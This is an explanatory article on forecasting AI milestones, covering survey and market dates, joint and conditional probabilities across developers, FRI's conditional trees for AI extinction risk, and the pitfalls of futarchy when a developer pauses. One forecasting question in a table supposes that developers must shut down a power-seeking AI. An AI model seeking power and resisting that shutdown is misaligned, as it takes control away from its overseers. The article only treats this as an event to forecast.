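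| Source and date | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2026 | One system passes the easier set of tests | May 2028 |
| AI Digest's respondents | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the harder set, including the robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
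| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals, if this happens by 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The different definitions mostly explain the order of the dates, since the tests on Metaculus are easier than doing every job. But they don't explain why the AI Impacts date is eight years earlier than the LEAP experts', even though the AI Impacts milestone requires more than LEAP's, including physical work.

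Even one group can give very different answers to similar questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI, reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to fully replace human labour or change the world as deeply. The second definition is stricter, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy. The experts' figures are even less reliable, because only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question.

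Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent, since teams in the 2022 tournament cited Metaculus and AI Impacts' survey to justify their forecasts. When one forecast changes, the people who produce the others can read about it and change theirs.

### Better forecasts or more recent ones

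A fair test of Manifold against the tournament would compare their forecasts on the same day. Manifold's 85% on the olympiad looks far better than the tournament's 2.3%, but the tournament forecasters had to stop on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and 21 months before Google DeepMind's silver-level score. If they had been able to answer again in August 2024, they would surely have given a much higher probability.

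The FrontierMath forecasts for 2025 come closer to such a test. In February 2025, a Manifold market with cash prizes, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, used the same question as AI Digest's survey. Traders gave a 59% chance that the best score would exceed 50%, and a 12% chance that it would fall between 40% and 45%, where it ended up. The survey's median of 40% was almost right. The market had only 14 traders, so its error is stronger evidence against thin markets than against markets in general.

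Metaculus and the tournament also asked about similar sets of tests for general AI. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus's forecast for its harder question was 2040. The tournament's version left out the robot, and the superforecasters' median was 2060. Both groups had access to the same news, so the 20-year difference must have come from how they interpreted it. Metaculus's date has since moved to 2032, which makes 2060 look too late. The Metaculus forecasters, who were not trading, therefore look better so far, though neither question has settled.

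There is little sign that trading itself has produced better AI forecasts. Where markets have done well, they have mostly had newer information. Newer information is still valuable to anyone who needs a forecast now, because survey results can be old by the time they appear. AI Impacts' were 21 months old when it published them. But a market stays current only while people trade in it. A contract on two developers might go months without a trade, leaving its price older than the latest answers from FRI's monthly panel.

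## Measuring dependence without a joint market

A panel or survey that already has a forecast for each developer can produce a joint probability by adding just one question about how likely developer B is to succeed if developer A does.

### Asking about B if A succeeds

Suppose a panel gives A a 60% chance of reaching a milestone, and gives B a 60% chance if A reaches it. Multiplying the two gives a 36% chance that both succeed. If the panel also gives B a 35% chance in the case where A fails, B's overall probability follows:

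P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B given not A)

B's overall chance is then 36% + 14%, or 50%. If the panel had separately given B a 65% chance, its answers would contradict each other, because B's overall chance has to lie between its two conditional chances, 35% and 60%. The gap between those two shows how much A's result matters to a forecast for B, and it would be zero if the developers' results were independent.

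Another check is to ask for the chance of A given that B succeeds. The joint probability is still 36%, so the answer should be 36% divided by 50%, or 72%. People who answer 60% to both questions have made a mistake.

An analyst can calculate the second conditional probability if no market exists for it. In 2022, a play-money market gave an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight combined this with the separate prices for a launch and a no-fly zone to get an implied 5.4% chance of a launch without a no-fly zone.

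### Finding the questions that matter most

A's success is only one of many events that might change a forecast for B. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding the most informative events, using the risk of human extinction from AI as their case. A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network that shows how much each event would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. FRI, which ran the study, built its trees in five steps:

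1. Interviewers asked 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100.
2. Each interviewee named events along the way that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability considerably.
3. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction if each event happened.
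4. FRI's staff turned the events into 75 questions with exact rules.
5. Eight superforecasters forecast the questions and estimated how each answer would change their own probability of extinction.

FRI then ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. This depends on both how likely the event is and how alarming it would be. For example, a forecaster might give extinction a 2% chance. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise that forecast to 11%, while its absence would lower it to 1%. Another has only a 0.1% chance but would raise the forecast to 50%. If one measures uncertainty by expected squared error, as the Brier score does, learning whether the first event happens would remove 4.6% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction on average, compared with 1.2% for the second.

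McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table gives the five best from each group, with the share of uncertainty about extinction that each would remove on average:

| Question from the interviews | Share | Popular platform question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
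| AI deprives many people of money, votes, movement, internet access or work | 3.55% | A well-known bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling every two years | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to shut down an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Limits on computing power | 0.13% |

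Among questions due to settle by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. The gap was slightly larger for questions due to settle between 2050 and 2070, but it could more easily have arisen by chance.

The interviews had an advantage in this comparison. FRI offered interviewees $1,000 if they produced one of the most valuable questions for forecasting extinction, whereas people on the platforms had forecast whatever interested them. The eight raters were also relatively sceptical of AI risk, and they were predicting their own changes of mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future research could check, as questions begin to settle in 2030, whether forecasters change their views as they expected.

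The same method could rank questions about developer B. By the squared-error measure, learning whether A succeeded would remove 6% of the uncertainty about B in the first example. Dependence of that strength is enough to raise the joint probability from 30% to 36%. If a question about chip supply removed 20%, a sponsor with room for only one extra question should probably ask that one, unless they needed the joint probability. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the full process takes a lot of work and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

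Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the forecasts to the public. The series includes FRI's extinction question, four of FRI's most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs. For each pair, forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator event happens and if it does not. A Manifold market, *Conditional on the following events*, covers similar pairs, and its traders gave extinction a higher chance if deep-learning revenue doubles every two years than if it does not. These pairs link AI events to a catastrophe, so they don't show how one developer's success is related to another's. Half of the forecasts will also go unscored, as with Metaculus's question on three developers limiting their models.

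### A forecast of correlation itself

Forecasters can also estimate the strength of a link directly. In Metaculus' *How correlated will progress be across subfields of AI* (2021), 18 forecasters estimated the correlation for the period from 2021 to 2025. Correlation runs from −1, when two quantities always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. The median forecast was 0.16, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 0.05 to 0.31.

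For two yes-or-no events with correlation ρ, the joint probability is

P(A) × P(B) + ρ × √( P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)) )

If A has a 60% chance and B has a 50% chance, a correlation of 0.16 makes the chance of both 34%, while 0.05 gives 31% and 0.31 gives 38%. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, because the correlation between subfields may differ from the correlation between developers. One company may make progress in language and images at once, and two companies may both make progress in language while image models do not improve.

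Metaculus closed the question on 1 January 2025 but still listed it as waiting for a result. The question's "spot score" grades forecasts as they stood at a single moment on 12 March 2021, two days after the question opened, so it measures only early judgement and does not reflect anything forecasters learned later.

Any result would depend heavily on the measure of progress. If two subfields' benchmark scores both rise every year, the scores will be highly correlated even if nothing connects the subfields. Their yearly improvements may still be unrelated, or even move in opposite directions. Five years of annual measurements is also a small sample. With so few measurements, the correlation between two unrelated subfields would typically land about 0.5 above or below zero by chance, so a result of 0.16 would be hard to tell from no link.

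### Models with a common cause

To build a common-cause model, a forecaster identifies what could make several developers succeed together and estimates how likely each one is to succeed with and without it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI progress is fast. Each developer has a 90% chance of reaching a milestone if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. In this model, once the speed of progress is known, one developer's result gives no further information about another's.

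Each developer then has a 48% chance overall (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%). The chance that both A and B succeed is 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.2², or 35%. Multiplying 48% by 48% would give only 23%.

The joint probability depends on how much the speed of progress affects each developer's chance. If each developer instead has a 60% chance when progress is fast and a 40% chance when it is slow, each still has a 48% chance overall, but the joint probability falls to 24%.

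| | Speed matters a lot | Speed matters a little | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's chance if progress is fast | 90% | 60% | 48% |
| Each developer's chance if progress is slow | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| Each developer's chance overall | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Both of two succeed | 35% | 24% | 23% |
| B's chance given that A succeeds | 72.5% | 50% | 48% |
| All of five succeed | 24% | 4% | 3% |

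Single-developer prices would be 48 cents in all three columns. The model is useful because it helps people find where they disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that forecasters put their own probabilities into the structure of someone else's model. Two people whose joint forecasts are 35% and 24% might find that they disagree only about how much a slowdown would hurt each developer, which is easier to investigate than the joint probability.

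Simulation models, such as the one the AI Futures Project uses to forecast AI progress, use a range of values for many uncertain quantities instead of classing progress as "fast" or "slow". The program draws a value for each quantity, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. If someone extended such a model to several developers, its estimate of the joint probability would be the share of runs in which they all reach the milestone.

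The links between developers would then depend on which values they share. The example gives 35% if each run draws one speed of progress for the whole industry and 23% if it draws a separate speed for each developer. Each developer succeeds in 48% of runs either way, so checking the model against forecasts for single developers would not reveal a mistake.

A modeller could estimate the shared part from how closely developers' past results have moved together. But only a few companies have been at the frontier, and only for a few years, so much of the estimate is likely to be judgement. Sarma and colleagues identify a lack of independent validation as a weakness of influential AI forecasting models. They recommend that outsiders challenge the main assumptions, test how much the results change when the inputs do, and compare predictions with outcomes. Reviewers of a joint forecast should first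 test its assumptions about which inputs the developers share.

### Betting on the hidden cause

Traders could supply these assumptions instead. In *Latent variables for prediction markets*, the forum user tailcalled proposes letting them bet on a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that affects several observable outcomes. The main example is when AI will code better than humans. Four events could indicate this: AI beats the best programmers on a benchmark, AI beats them in a competition, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares on his blog that AI is better, or the number of human software engineers halves. Each is an imperfect sign, so the market treats them as separate indicators of one underlying ability.

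In the simplest version, the latent variable has a few possible states, and the probability of a set of results x₁ to xₙ is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over states y of P(y) × P(x₁ given y) × … × P(xₙ given y)

Traders can change the probability of a state or the probability of one indicator in that state. With two states and ten developers as indicators, the market stores 21 numbers, as many as the earlier network for chip supply.

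The market pays traders only for how well their changes predicted the observable results, so nobody has to decide whether progress was "fast". Suppose b is $100 and a trader raises the chance of fast progress from 40% to 60% in the two-developer example. The probability that both succeed rises from 34.8% to 50.2%, while the probability that only A succeeds falls from 13.2% to 11.8% and the probability that neither succeeds falls from 38.8% to 26.2%. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader gains $36.64 if both succeed, loses $11.21 if only one does, and loses $39.27 if neither does.

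Tailcalled recommends at least three indicators because two are not enough to determine the hidden variable. With developers A and B, the observable results determine only three numbers: A's probability, B's probability, and the joint probability. The two-state model has five unknowns: the chance of fast progress, and each developer's chance when progress is fast and when it is slow. Many sets of values would therefore fit the same results. Adding a third developer raises both counts to seven.

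In comments on *Latent variables for prediction markets*, a Manifold developer was very sceptical that the design would improve on ordinary and conditional markets, because real situations seemed to have too many connections for a simple model. The developer also warned that prices would be less accurate if traders couldn't sell their positions before the market settled, but thought this could be solved in theory. Tailcalled built a demonstration but later became less enthusiastic, partly because of doubts about whether gathering forecasts is useful at all. For AI milestones, an exchange can get most of the benefit from an exact LMSR, which lets traders express any pattern of dependence between milestones without naming its cause. The latent-variable design would be more useful when there are too many indicators to list every combination of outcomes.

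### If one developer pauses

Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts so that governments can see how their choices would affect AI progress. Even a correct conditional probability can be seriously misleading when used this way. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight distinguishes P(B given A), the chance of B after learning that A happened, from P(B given do(A)), the chance of B if somebody makes A happen. Conditional markets estimate P(B given A), but someone deciding whether to cause A needs P(B given do(A)).

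Take the question "If developer A pauses its research, will developer B reach the milestone?" Suppose again that progress has a 40% chance of being fast. A has a 50% chance of pausing if progress is fast, because its own models alarm it, and a 10% chance if progress is slow. Without a pause, B has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, as before. A pause lowers B's chance by 10 percentage points in both cases, because B can no longer copy A's ideas.

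| | If A pauses | If A does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is fast | 77% | 27% |
| B's chance, as a conditional market should price it | 64% | 39% |
| B's chance if an outsider had decided for A | 38% | 48% |

A regulator reading the market prices would conclude that a pause at A raises B's chances by 25 points, when it actually lowers them by 10. The traders made no mistake, because a pause is strong evidence that progress is fast, and fast progress helps B more than losing A's ideas hurts it.

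The objection does not affect joint probabilities, which are calculated from the ordinary conditional price. A has a 26% chance of pausing, and B has a 64% chance of reaching the milestone if A pauses, so the chance of both is 26% × 64%, or about 17%. Using the causal figure of 38% instead would give the wrong answer.

Asking whether A will pause next month and whether B will succeed next year would rule out B's success as a cause of A's pause. Fast progress would still influence both events.

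### Hanson's replies and random decisions

Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, the use of conditional markets to make decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he accepts that conditional and causal estimates can differ, but only when the decision-maker uses information that the prices do not reflect. If traders in the example already knew that progress was fast, they would give B an 80% chance with a pause and 90% without one, and the 10-point difference would be correct. He therefore suggests letting people with the decision-maker's information trade, and announcing exactly when the decision will be made.

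Dynomight had also argued that letting the market make the decision would not help. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. People trade contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader can safely pay 90 cents for coin B if everyone will learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, the trader gains 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and the trader gets a refund.

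*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, ran this as a real market. Traders did bid coin B well above coin A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the early price was misleading, and says this happened because new information arrived after traders set the price but before somebody made the decision. He proposes making the decision immediately after the prices form. If the right time is uncertain, the market should offer "wait" as a third option each time.

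These remedies work better for a company asking a market about its own decision than for outsiders trading on whether a rival will pause. The people who know why A might pause are its own staff, and companies such as OpenAI forbid employees to trade on what they know. A is also unlikely to announce a decision date in advance.

Randomising the decision breaks the link between a pause and the reasons for it. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip makes the decision. Traders would then price B at 38% with a pause and 48% without, since the coin flip is unrelated to AI progress. Hanson suggests a less demanding version, which cancels a random 5% of changes that would otherwise go ahead, though he notes that this guarantees good estimates only for what happens without the change.

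*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on the results of randomised experiments that one person ran on themselves. Only two of the markets had been scored, one on vitamin D and one on a time-management method, so they provide little evidence of the markets' accuracy. Randomisation is also harder to apply to AI research than to vitamins. A company that fears its own model should not continue research because of a coin toss, and few companies would stop profitable work because of one.

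A natural experiment might sometimes work instead. Dynomight describes Hanson's suggestion for election markets that take effect only if the vote is very close, so that the winner is almost random. A similar market could take effect only if A's board approves or rejects a pause by a single vote. Even then, a narrow vote might be evidence of how worried the company was.

### When most bets are refunded

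The die also leads to refunds on 95% of bets, which gives traders little reason to do research. A market conditional on a pause by A might be just as unlikely to activate. Suppose A has a 2% chance of pausing within a year, and a trader finds a conditional contract on which a $1,000 stake would earn $100 on average if A pauses. The expected profit is only $2, while the same money would earn $50 at 5% interest, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

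Raising the stakes can restore the incentive. Under one of Dynomight's schemes, a bet with a one-in-ten chance of taking effect becomes ten times as large if it does. But a trader who would normally risk $100 would need $1,000 available to cover a loss. An exchange could instead let traders use one stake in many conditional markets at once, as long as only one of those markets can take effect.

Refunds also prevent traders from collecting profits right away. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, describes a trader who buys 100 contracts at 50% and sells them at 75%. The trader seems to have made 25, but the exchange cannot pay it out because it may have to undo both trades. Bailey would replace conditional bets with four contracts, one for each combination of decision and outcome. Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides on war and troop movements,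 uses the same approach.

In the pause example, a contract on "A pauses and B succeeds" would cost about 17 cents, and one on "A pauses and B fails" about 9. Dividing the first price by the sum of the two gives B's 64% chance of success after a pause. No trades have to be refunded, and traders can sell whenever they find a buyer. But the division becomes unreliable when a pause is unlikely. If a pause had a 2% chance, the two contracts would be worth about 1.3 and 0.7 cents. On an exchange that prices in whole cents, both would round to 1 cent, and the implied chance of success would be 50%.
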